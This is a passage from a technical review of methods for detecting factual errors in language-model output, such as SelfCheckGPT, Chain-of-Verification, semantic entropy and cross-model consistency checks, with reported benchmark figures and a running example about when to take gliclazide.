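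The same starting point can lead to the opposite conclusion. In its fourth sentence, the chatbot defended its advice by saying that gliclazide stimulates the pancreas and that meals don't affect this. The dataset labels that sentence wrong but both claims extracted from it correct. The error is therefore in the inference, which was lost when the sentence was split into claims. A checker that reasons from the drug's mechanism could easily make the same inference.

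Reasoning also changes what the score measures. If $c$ stands for a possible chain of reasoning, the model's overall probability of ending with "False" is

$$P(\text{False} \mid \text{claim}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{claim})\, P(\text{False} \mid \text{claim}, c).$$

A single run samples one chain of reasoning and reports only the probability of the verdict given that chain. Suppose 70% of chains argue against the claim and end with a 0.98 probability of "False", while the other 30% argue for it and end with 0.02. The overall probability of "False" is 0.69, but a single run gives either 0.98 or 0.02. The reasoning has already determined the verdict by the time the model states it, so the score no longer shows how close the decision was. Averaging over several chains would show this, but it requires generating several long outputs per claim.

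Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of overconfidence in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*. They suspected that a model which reasons while it recalls becomes anchored to the first fact it writes, so their method separates the two. The model lists the facts it needs to answer a question, names sources for them, reasons over the facts, and only then answers. For gliclazide, it might list that the drug lowers blood sugar, can upset the stomach and is usually taken with breakfast, name the NHS as a source, and conclude that "any time of day" is wrong. The model also generates the source's name from its weights, without opening the NHS page.

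The researchers tested Fact-and-Reflection on a version of GPT-3, using factual questions and yes-or-no questions that need some inference, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Expected calibration error was 30.3 percentage points with an ordinary prompt, 29.6 with chain-of-thought and 22.8 with Fact-and-Reflection. A second measure treats right and wrong answers separately, so that too much confidence in some cannot cancel too little in others. On that measure, chain-of-thought raised the error from 54.6 to 62.3, while Fact-and-Reflection lowered it to 47.0. Both errors were higher when the researchers left out either the sources or the reflection.

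Fact-and-Reflection also made the model's expressions of doubt a better sign that an answer was wrong. The model added a remark such as "there is not yet sufficient evidence" to 8.8% of its answers, and only 25% of those were right, compared with 67% of the others. With chain-of-thought, it expressed doubt less often, and 60% of its doubtful answers were right, compared with 70% of the rest.

These experiments measured a model's confidence in its own answers to questions. They did not test whether the method finds false claims in finished text, and better calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking of claims. To check a claim with the method, Liu and colleagues had the model recall relevant facts, reason over them and then give the usual verdict.

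### Chain-of-Verification and the hidden draft

Chain-of-Verification makes the model ask questions about its own answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed it to correct answers, not to score them. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It plans questions that would test the facts in the draft.
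3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a revised answer that takes the results into account.

In the paper's opening example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, it correctly answered Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg.

The versions of the method differ in what the prompt contains during the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt. The two-step version puts the questions into a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, without the draft or the other answers.

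Hiding the draft matters because a language model predicts each token from all the text before it, and text that has already appeared becomes more likely to appear again. If the draft says that Clinton was born in New York, the model is likely to repeat "New York" when asked where she was born. Without the draft, the model has only the question and its weights, so the earlier error can't make the correct answer, "Chicago", less likely. Hiding the draft doesn't help if the weights favour the wrong answer.

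Dhuliawala and colleagues tried the method on four tasks with Llama 65B, an open model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The tasks were 56 questions that asked for a list of people of a given profession born in a given city, 55 that asked for a list of members of a Wikipedia category (such as Mexican animated horror films), 418 with several short answers each, and a set of biographies. They scored the lists by precision, the short answers by F1 and the biographies by FActScore.

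| Task | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factored, with a separate comparison step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by birthplace (precision) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Wikipedia categories (precision) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| Several short answers (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft improved the result on every task. The largest gain on biographies came from an extra step in which the model compared each new answer with the draft and noted any inconsistencies.

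Much of the improvement comes from deleting claims. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives roughly 9.3 supported facts before and 8.8 after, while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. This is encouraging for fact-checking, which requires identifying wrong statements but not replacing them. However, a checker that rejected a third of the right names would still raise many false alarms.

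Only about 17% of the names in the original birthplace lists were right, yet the model answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly, so it could often have caught its own errors. In the factored version, open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, with a precision of 0.22 against 0.19 on the category lists. In examples from ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with a claim put to it as a yes-or-no question, whether or not the claim was true. With a question like "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?", the draft's error is still in the prompt even though the draft is not, and the same happens with a direct true-or-false check of a claim.

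Liu and colleagues turned the factored version into a checker by having the model write questions about each statement, answer them independently and then judge the statement using the answers. For gliclazide, a good question would be "When should patients take gliclazide, and should they take it with food?" The model answers without seeing the chatbot's advice. If it writes "with a meal, at the same time each day", the final prompt puts that answer next to the claim, which makes the conflict easy to see.

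### What the extra steps can add or lose

Each of these procedures can also fail in ways that a direct question cannot. The checker might write that gliclazide acts only when blood sugar is high, which is false and makes taking it on an empty stomach seem safe. It might ask what gliclazide treats, answer correctly, and treat that answer as support for a claim about timing. Or it might move on to side effects and never return to the question of meals. The Chain-of-Verification checker succeeds only if its question covers the disputed detail, its answer is right, and it notices the conflict when comparing the answer with the claim. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed about 73% of the time.

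False facts in a model's reasoning seem to lead to wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in a large number of reasoning traces. On their harder set of questions, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. The difference persisted but was much smaller. Some of the remaining difference may be noise, because the comparison used as few as ten traces of each kind per question.

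Chain-of-thought prompting without questions or recalled facts did not improve accuracy in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiments. Telling Llama 2 to think step by step lowered its precision on the birthplace lists from 0.12 to 0.08 and barely changed the accuracy of its biographies. The model is old, and the experiments tested how well it wrote answers, not how well it checked them. But Liu and colleagues found that multi-step methods generally detected errors less well than a direct question. They cite earlier work suggesting that reasoning mainly helps with maths and symbolic problems, where a model has to carry out steps and keep track of the results.

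Liu and colleagues had a small Qwen model write the extra text in four ways, then used GPT-4 to judge its factuality (whether it was true) and diversity (whether it did more than repeat the claim). In one, chain-of-thought, the model reasoned before giving its verdict. In the other three, it gave its verdict first and then explained it, with either no context, the earlier statements, or its own earlier explanations in the prompt. Chain-of-thought had the lowest factuality and the highest diversity. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model is more likely to invent facts when it reasons freely, and that giving the verdict first steers the explanation towards what the model believes.

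This result is less decisive than it sounds because of how factuality and diversity are measured. An explanation that repeats a true claim is automatically factual, and about 96% of the sentences in the medical test set are free of errors, so a method that mostly repeats claims would score very well on factuality there. Repetition would lower factuality on the WikiBio biographies, where three-quarters of the sentences contain an error, but Liu and colleagues describe the pattern across all three datasets together. Diversity rises with every new statement, true or invented. In this test, chain-of-thought produced more new material and a larger share of its text was false, but the test didn't measure how much of the new material was useful.

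### Verdict first or explanation first?

In their own method, Liu and colleagues ask the model to choose True, False or Not sure and then explain why. They take the score from the first token, before the model writes the explanation, so the reasoning in it can neither improve nor worsen the score. For the claim being checked, this is therefore an ordinary true-or-false check. The explanation matters only for later claims, because it goes into their prompts.

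One objection to giving the verdict first is that the model's explanation then just justifies that verdict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model had to judge whether Dermovate and Daivonex are treatments for psoriasis, which they are. It answered "False" and then explained that neither was a recognised treatment. Such an explanation looks like independent evidence to a reader, and to a checker that uses it as context, but it only elaborates on the wrong first token.

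*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) measured how often a model defends a wrong verdict it has been given. The model tested, LLaDA-8B, is a diffusion model, which fills in all parts of its output gradually instead of writing from left to right, so Devasier could fix a wrong verdict in place and let the model complete the explanation. The model defended the wrong verdict in 56% of cases, usually with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. For example, when it had to treat as false the true claim that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020, it wrote that the date was wrong and gave a false one, September 26. In the other 44%, its explanation contradicted the verdict. When Devasier then hid the verdicts and had the model judge the claims from explanations produced this way, its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% from explanations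 written by people.

Explaining first wasn't clearly better in the same study. Devasier gave three models 500 real-world claims along with the evidence needed to judge them:

| Model | Verdict first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with thinking | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

The differences are 7 to 14 claims out of 500, from single runs, so they could easily be chance. LLaDA's verdict was fixed early whichever order the prompt specified. When Devasier delayed the verdict until 90% of the explanation was written, accuracy fell to 71.9%, because errors in the explanation turned correct verdicts into wrong ones. This supports the worry about free reasoning, although LLaDA is a diffusion model and may not behave like an ordinary one, and none of these models had to recall the facts from memory.

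Other recent evidence favours having the model explain before it decides. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that models judged answer quality less consistently when they had to give a decision without an explanation. That task is broader than fact-checking, though, and consistent judgements can still be wrong. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, report a practical problem with reading the verdict from the first token. When three Qwen3 models had to choose the better of two responses, they did not open with a verdict in 12% to 49% of cases. Forcing a choice from the first token in those cases returned whichever response came first in the prompt. Models that did open with a verdict then reasoned their way to the opposite one in up to 5.5% of cases.

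With reasoning models, the order of the two parts of the visible answer matters less, because the model has already reasoned before it writes either one. This may explain why the order made so little difference to Qwen3-8B. The verdict in the first visible token then depends on one particular chain of reasoning, which loses information as described above. These models also don't necessarily reason well about facts by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved four reasoning models on factual questions but not on maths. The gains were small, at 1.1% and 1.3% for one model on two sets of questions.

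The evidence doesn't favor one order of reasoning and answering for every checker. For a small model that isn't trained to reason, a first-token score takes little compute and avoids errors introduced by the model's own explanations. For a model that reasons before it answers, the better recall results suggest letting it reason, ideally more than once.

### Splitting the judgement into criteria

Human-like Criteria Probing tells the checker what to think about. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, presented the method at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The prompt contains a question, an answer and five general criteria: factual accuracy, logic, precise meaning, social fairness and timing. The model derives more specific criteria for the case, gives each a weight, writes an analysis and ends with a score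 from 1 (severe hallucination) to 10 (none). In theory, the overall score is the weighted sum of a score for each criterion,

$$s = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

In their example, the question is which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics, and the answer being checked is "Norway". The model gives 60% of the weight to factual grounding and 20% each to timing and precise meaning. It notes that the Games took place in St. Moritz, Switzerland, finds no problem with timing, and gives an overall score of 1. That can't be the weighted sum if a criterion with no problem gets 10, because the total would then be at least $0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.8$. The prompt asks for only an overall score, so the model seems to choose it directly instead of calculating it. This is probably better, because with the same weights the gliclazide claim could get 2 for accuracy and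 10 for everything else and end up with 5.2, even though all that matters is that it is wrong.

The method's main results come from a trained checker. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO on answers to questions from existing datasets. They describe the training as needing no ground-truth hallucination labels. Nobody marked the answers as true or false, but each question came with a reference answer that people had verified. An automatic similarity measure compared each answer with the reference and set a target score $t$ from 1 to 10. The reward for a properly formatted score $s$ was $1 - |s - t|/9$, so a score of 5 for an answer with a target of 2 earned 0.67. The finished checker needs no reference answers, but it falls outside this report's scope because it is a specially trained model.

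An ablation on TriviaQA separates the effect of the criteria prompt from that of training. For answers by Llama-3.1-8B, simple self-evaluation had an AUROC of 56.1, the criteria prompt without training reached 66.5, and the trained checker reached 86.3. Training accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The trained checker also had an advantage in this test, because the same similarity measure supplied its training targets and determined which test answers counted as hallucinations.

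Even the ten-point gain before training may not come entirely from the criteria. Llama appears to have judged its own answers in the self-evaluation baseline, while Qwen judged them in the criteria method. A fairer comparison would ask Qwen to score the same answers from 1 to 10 without the criteria.

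## What does disagreement between repeated answers reveal?

Consistency methods ask the model the same question several more times and check whether the new answers agree with the first. The answers can differ because a model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability, so nearly every run produces it. After "John Smith is a", the model spreads its probability over many professions, so one run may produce "carpenter" and the next "lawyer". Facts the model has learned should therefore recur across samples, while invented details should vary.

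This premise can fail in both directions. *SAC3* (2023) calls self-consistency "neither necessary nor sufficient" for establishing that a statement is true. If a model's weights strongly favour the false claim that patients can take gliclazide at any time of day, twenty new answers will repeat it, and the error will look like a remembered fact. This can happen even when the model has also learned the right answer. Conversely, the first answer may be right and some of the new ones wrong. New answers can also differ from a true statement without being wrong, because many questions have several good answers and a second biography may omit a detail from the first.

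*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compared the averages of several detection scores, including perplexity and entropy, for correct and incorrect answers, and then for answers that did and did not depend on how the prompt was worded. The scores separated prompt-dependent answers from stable ones better than they separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Disagreement is therefore mainly a sign that a model has no settled answer, and its value for fact-checking depends on how many errors arise from the lack of one.

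### Comparing whole answers: SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT takes the answer to be checked and has the same model generate 20 more at a temperature of 1. It then compares each sentence of the original answer with every new one. In the version that performed best, an LLM reads one new answer at a time and replies Yes or No to whether it supports the sentence. A "Yes" counts as 0, a "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the hallucination score of sentence $i$ is the average over the $N$ samples:

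$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n .$$

If a model wrongly says that gliclazide can be taken at any time, and 14 of 20 new answers say to take it with a meal while six repeat the error, the original statement scores 0.7. The score estimates the probability that another answer would not support the statement. It resembles the probability scores described earlier, but it needs only the text of the answers and isn't affected by changes in wording.

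No suitable test set existed, so Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences, judging 39.9% entirely invented, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate. The table gives each method's PR-AUC for finding false sentences, and the correlation between its average score for a passage and the annotators' average score.

| Method | How it compares a sentence with the new answers | PR-AUC, sentences | Correlation, passages |
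|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Finds the most similar sentence in each new answer | 82.0 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | Writes multiple-choice questions and checks whether each new answer leads to the same choice | 84.3 | 0.61 |
| Unigram | Finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across all the answers | 85.6 | 0.65 |
| NLI | Uses an inference model to estimate whether each new answer contradicts the sentence | 92.5 | 0.74 |
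| Prompt | Asks an LLM whether each new answer supports the sentence | 93.4 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | No comparison | 83.2 | 0.57 |
| Random scores | No comparison | 73.0 | – |

Random scores get 73.0 on this task because nearly three-quarters of the sentences are false, which makes the 93.4 less impressive. Manakul and colleagues also set a harder task, finding the entirely invented sentences in passages that were only partly invented. On that task, the prompt version scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random scores.

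SelfCheckGPT also replaced the 20 new answers with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. This hardly changed the score for false sentences in general (93.6), but it raised the score on the harder task from 53.2 to 65.3 and the correlation for whole passages from 0.78 to 0.86. Repeated answers are thus a good substitute for evidence when a model invents most of a biography, but a weaker one when it mixes facts with inventions.

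Making 20 comparisons per sentence took 38,160 short questions, which cost about $20 with ChatGPT and $200 with GPT-3 at the prices of the time. With ChatGPT, that is about 8 cents a passage, not counting the cost of generating the new answers. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the passage correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. The inference model costs less to run than an LLM, and Manakul and colleagues suggest that it may be the most practical choice.

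Newer models haven't changed these results much. Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) repeated the Yes-or-No comparison on the same passages in *SelfCheckAgent*, a system that combines several such scores. GPT-4o reached 94.0 for false sentences and Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.9. Only the model used to check the answers is newer, since the passages are still GPT-3's. The method did much worse on 998 problems from a mathematics competition, where GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human labels, or 0.31 when it reasoned first. One likely reason is that correct solutions to the same problem can differ widely and wrong ones can share a mistake.

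### Asking for one fact again: ChatProtect

Generating whole new answers can make a true detail look like a hallucination if a good answer could leave it out. If a true fact about someone's early career appears in only three of 20 new biographies, the other 17 don't support it, so it scores 0.85. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced ChatProtect, which avoids this problem by making the model state the same fact again.

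ChatProtect uses a small extraction model to turn each sentence into a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "He; was born; on August 15, 1955". It deletes the object, then prompts the generator with the preceding text and the incomplete triple to write a sentence that fills the gap. An LLM then compares the old and new sentences, explains whether they contradict each other, and ends with Yes or No. In the paper's example, ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, but wrote 1960 when it filled the gap. His Wikipedia page gives 1957, so both dates were wrong.

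The prompt has to leave the model enough freedom to contradict itself, but not so much that it changes the subject. When Mündler and colleagues had ChatGPT continue the text, the new sentence was often about something else, and they found contradictions for only 5.1% of sentences. When they had it rephrase the old sentence, it kept the meaning, and they found contradictions for 0.2%. The rate was 10.3% when ChatGPT wrote and answered questions about the sentence, and 17.7% when it filled the gap.

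A contradiction between two answers is more informative than a mere difference because at least one of the statements must be false, though it doesn't show which. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false. In the rest, one was true, and sometimes that was the original, so a checker that deletes every contradicted sentence will delete some correct ones.

With ChatGPT as both generator and reader, the method recognised contradictions with a precision of 84.2% and a recall of 83.2%. These figures measure how well ChatGPT could tell whether two given sentences conflict. A false statement that it repeats word for word creates no conflict and so doesn't count as a miss, which means the method must catch a smaller share of all false sentences than the recall figure suggests.

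Explaining first helped here. Asking directly for Yes or No gave an F1 of 73.1%, against 83.7% with an explanation before the conclusion. The earlier doubts about free reasoning apply less to this step because both sentences are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall anything. (Telling it to think step by step gave 67.4%, so the kind of explanation mattered too.)

ChatProtect uses many tokens even though it compares only two sentences at a time. ChatGPT used 259 tokens on average to write a description, and detection used 79 times as many, which cost about 4 cents. Each prompt repeats the text before the sentence being checked, so the total number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the description's length.

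### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is a more formal measure of disagreement between short answers to a single question. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extended it to longer texts. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. Ordinary entropy treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes, so a model that gives the same answer in different words looks uncertain. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring the spread.

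Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test when the question is what the capital of France is. The test has to run both ways because "He was born in Paris" entails "He was born in France", but the reverse doesn't hold. An LLM or a smaller inference model makes these judgements. If $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ falls into cluster $c$, then

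$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

The standard version computes each cluster's probability from the token probabilities of its answers. A discrete version needs only text and uses the share of answers in each cluster. Suppose ten answers about gliclazide split into seven that say to take it with breakfast, two that say any time of day and one that says at bedtime. The entropy is

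$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, and they give 0 even if all ten are wrong.

Semantic entropy assigns one score to the whole question, so all ten answers share the score of 0.80, including the bedtime answer that the other nine contradict. SelfCheckGPT would compare each answer with the other nine, giving the breakfast answers about 0.33 and the bedtime answer 1. Semantic entropy is a good way to decide whether to trust the model on a question at all, but it doesn't identify which of the model's answers is wrong.

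A small sample can also miss a model's uncertainty. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance that ten samples will all agree, and the measured entropy will then be 0.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw could have changed them. When they asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Their definition excludes misconceptions learned from the training data and systematic mistakes in reasoning.

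The tests of semantic entropy covered six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions on trivia, biology, school maths and other subjects. Using ten samples per question, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True) with solved examples in the prompt. These figures depend on automatic comparison with reference answers to decide which answers were wrong. The tests included every kind of wrong answer, so semantic entropy's lead suggests that arbitrary errors were common in these models. P(True) improved with model size, so the lead may be smaller for the much larger models now in use.

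Clustering also causes some failures. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one answer gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them into separate clusters and wrongly flagged a correct answer. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic clusters with those of a human rater. Clustering by an LLM, by an inference model and by distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) all scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement. Embeddings take less computation, since ten answers that all differ require up to 90 entailment checks but only ten embeddings. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) builds its clusters entirely from these distances.

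**From questions to claims.** To check a claim in a finished text by comparing repeated answers, a checker first needs a question that the claim would answer. Regenerating the next sentence of a biography doesn't work, because one attempt may describe the person's family and the next their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims and had an LLM write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times. They computed the entropy over those three answers plus the original claim, then averaged it across the claim's questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method ranked errors better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true.

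Including the claim among the answers can give it a lower hallucination score when every new answer contradicts it than when one agrees with it. Suppose the question is "When should patients take gliclazide?", the claim is "at any time of day", and all three new answers are "with breakfast". The split is three to one, which has an entropy of 0.56. If one new answer had agreed with the claim, the split would be two to two, with an entropy of 0.69. Counting the new answers that disagree with the claim would rank these cases correctly.

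### Rebuilding the question from the answer

*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) checks an answer by having a model reconstruct the question from it. The method starts with a prompt that contains several solved examples, each a question followed by its answer. It reverses the examples so that each answer comes first, adds the answer to be checked, and has a model write the missing question. After five attempts, it embeds the reconstructed questions and measures their average similarity to the original. If the answer listed the wrong cast for a film, the reconstructed questions should be about a different film, and the similarity will be low.

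They tested this on film casts and on the authors and publication years of books, using answers from GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models. With GPT-3 rebuilding the questions, AUROC was higher than SelfCheckGPT's in all six comparisons, by 0.004 to 0.053. Rebuilding the questions with three models gave the best results for films, with an AUROC of 0.874 on the smaller Llama model's answers, compared with 0.820 for SelfCheckGPT. That version also produced 15 reconstructions instead of five, which may explain some of the gain.

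In the film test, an answer counts as a hallucination if the overlap between its cast list and the true one is under 80%, so a correct but incomplete list can fail. This strict standard may partly explain the smaller Llama model's 87% hallucination rate.

Reconstructing the question from a model's answer can expose an error that the model repeats each time it answers, but popular misconceptions may go undetected by both checks. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably turn "Sydney" back into a question about the capital of Australia. Correct answers can also fail if they fit many questions. "With breakfast" is good advice for taking gliclazide and many other drugs, so nobody could recover the original question from it. The method suits distinctive answers, such as a list of actors, much better than ordinary advice.

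### Smaller facts and fewer calls

Two methods from 2025 change how much text each check covers. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, ConFactCheck, which is designed to use fewer LLM calls. It picks out the key facts in a sentence, such as names and dates, and a small off-the-shelf model writes one question for each. An LLM answers each question once, choosing likely words instead of sampling at random, and another LLM decides whether the answer matches the text. For "Argentina won the World Cup in the years 1978, 1986 and 2006", the answer to the question about the years is 1978, 1986 and 2022, which reveals the error and its location.

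A single answer can't show whether other attempts would differ, so ConFactCheck also uses the probabilities of the five most likely tokens when the checker answers. If they are nearly equal, it treats the fact as a hallucination even though the answer matched. This second test raised the PR-AUC by 0.01 to 0.10, but the full method therefore needs token probabilities as well as text.

The table compares it with the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT, using PR-AUC. The first three columns are sets of questions and the last is the set of GPT-3 biographies.

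| Method and model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | WebQA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| ConFactCheck, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| ConFactCheck, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

ConFactCheck wins three of the eight comparisons, ties one and loses four, including both comparisons on biographies. It is more efficient, making 3.8 calls per answer on Natural Questions where SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples, but the time with Llama fell only from 13.4 seconds to 9.5. Picking random words instead of names and dates worked almost as well, so the benefit seems to come from asking specific questions rather than from choosing the facts carefully.

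One of ConFactCheck's reported failures looks more like a correct detection. An answer gave the right building, the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, but added that it was built in 1952, although construction ran from 1871 to 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the answer because of the date. This counted as a false alarm because the benchmark's label covered only the building's name.

*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated answers to check a passage one fact at a time. An LLM first converts the passage into triples such as "Robert Smith; member of; The Cure". The simplest version also extracts triples from the new answers and scores each original triple by the share of new answers that lack it, so a triple found in 15 of 20 scores 0.25. Another version has an LLM judge whether the text of each new answer supports the triple, which allows for differences in wording.

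On the GPT-3 biographies, the second version of FactSelfCheck reached a PR-AUC of 93.4 for individual facts, against 86.2 for SelfCheckGPT. This comparison gives FactSelfCheck an advantage, because SelfCheckGPT could only give each fact the score of the sentences it came from. On whole sentences, SelfCheckGPT was slightly ahead, at 93.6 to 92.5. Scoring a sentence by the highest score among its facts worked better than using the average, which supports the maximum rule that Liu and colleagues use.

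Finer detail is more clearly useful for repairing a text. Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o correct the biographies from memory and checked the results against Wikipedia. With no hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspicious sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspicious facts to 31%. The paper correctly describes the last result as a 35.5% increase in relative terms, but 64% of the sentences were still false. FactSelfCheck needs more computation than SelfCheckGPT because it adds several extraction steps to the same repeated answers.

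### Why a second model can help

All the methods above can miss an error that the generator makes every time. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) helps explain why by dividing uncertainty about meaning into two parts. The first is the spread of answers under a single model, which semantic entropy measures. The second is uncertainty about whether that model's weights are the right ones, which is very hard to estimate for a large model. Drawing more samples improves the estimate of the first part but not of the second.

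Asking a different model is a crude way to check for mistakes that one model repeats, because a model with different training may not have picked up the same ones. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) uses this idea in a checker called FINCH-ZK. It rewords the user's question in several ways and sends the versions to several models. A judge model then compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer, and scores it 0 if they agree, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the comparison is inconclusive. A weighted average of these scores gives the hallucination score. In the paper's example, a short biography said that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport received his doctorate from Berkeley, and the comparison pointed to the correct university, Brandeis.

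On FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers with human labels, FINCH-ZK had an F1 of 65.1 for whole answers and 49.2 for single sentences, compared with 62.0 and 46.8 for SelfCheckGPT. When Goel and colleagues took all the new answers from one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, FINCH-ZK's F1 fell to 62.0 for whole answers and 48.5 for sentences, so using several models added 3.1 and 0.7 points.

That comparison is between one outside model and several, so it doesn't quite test whether a second model exposes errors that the first repeats. FELM dates from 2023, so Claude 4 Sonnet can't have written its answers, and even the version with one model was checking another model's work. A separate experiment on correcting answers comes closer. Claude 4 Sonnet answered 198 difficult science questions and got 71.7% right. FINCH-ZK's corrections raised this to 75.8% with several models, but left it at 71.7% when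 Claude supplied all the new answers. We would expect this difference if Claude was repeating some of its errors, but it is only eight questions.

The choice of judge made a larger difference than the choice of models to sample. With Llama 4 Scout as the judge, F1 for whole answers on FELM rose from 65.1 to 76.3. It caught far more of the wrong answers, raising recall from 53.2% to 80.5%, though precision fell. Mündler and colleagues also found that F1 rose from 83.7% to 86.5% when GPT-4 replaced ChatGPT in comparing ChatGPT's sentences. GPT-4 found slightly fewer of the contradictions than ChatGPT, but 91.3% of those it reported were real, up from 84.2%.

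Checking with ten new answers cost 36 times as much as writing the original, compared with 29 times for SelfCheckGPT. Using three new answers and judging all the sentences in one call reduced this to about eight times. More samples didn't reliably help. F1 for whole answers was 66.7 with five samples and 64.5 with 20.

Two models are most likely to share an error when it has a common source. Both may have learned the same misconception from widely copied web pages, one may have trained on text that the other generated, or both may have been trained before the facts changed. Goel and colleagues warn that agreement between models may amplify such shared biases. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false and come out the same every time. A second model repeats 40 of the false claims and contradicts the other 60, but it also wrongly contradicts 45 of the 900 true ones. A checker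 that flags every contradiction catches 60% of the errors, and 57% of its flags are correct. If the second model instead repeats 80 of the false claims, the checker catches only 20% of the errors, and 31% of its flags are correct.

Agreement is also stronger evidence for some claims than for others. Two models that each invent a birth date for an obscure person are unlikely to produce the same one, so a match suggests that both learned it from somewhere. A match on a popular belief is much weaker evidence, because both models would probably repeat it whether or not it was true.

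## Does surrounding text help the checker or mislead it?

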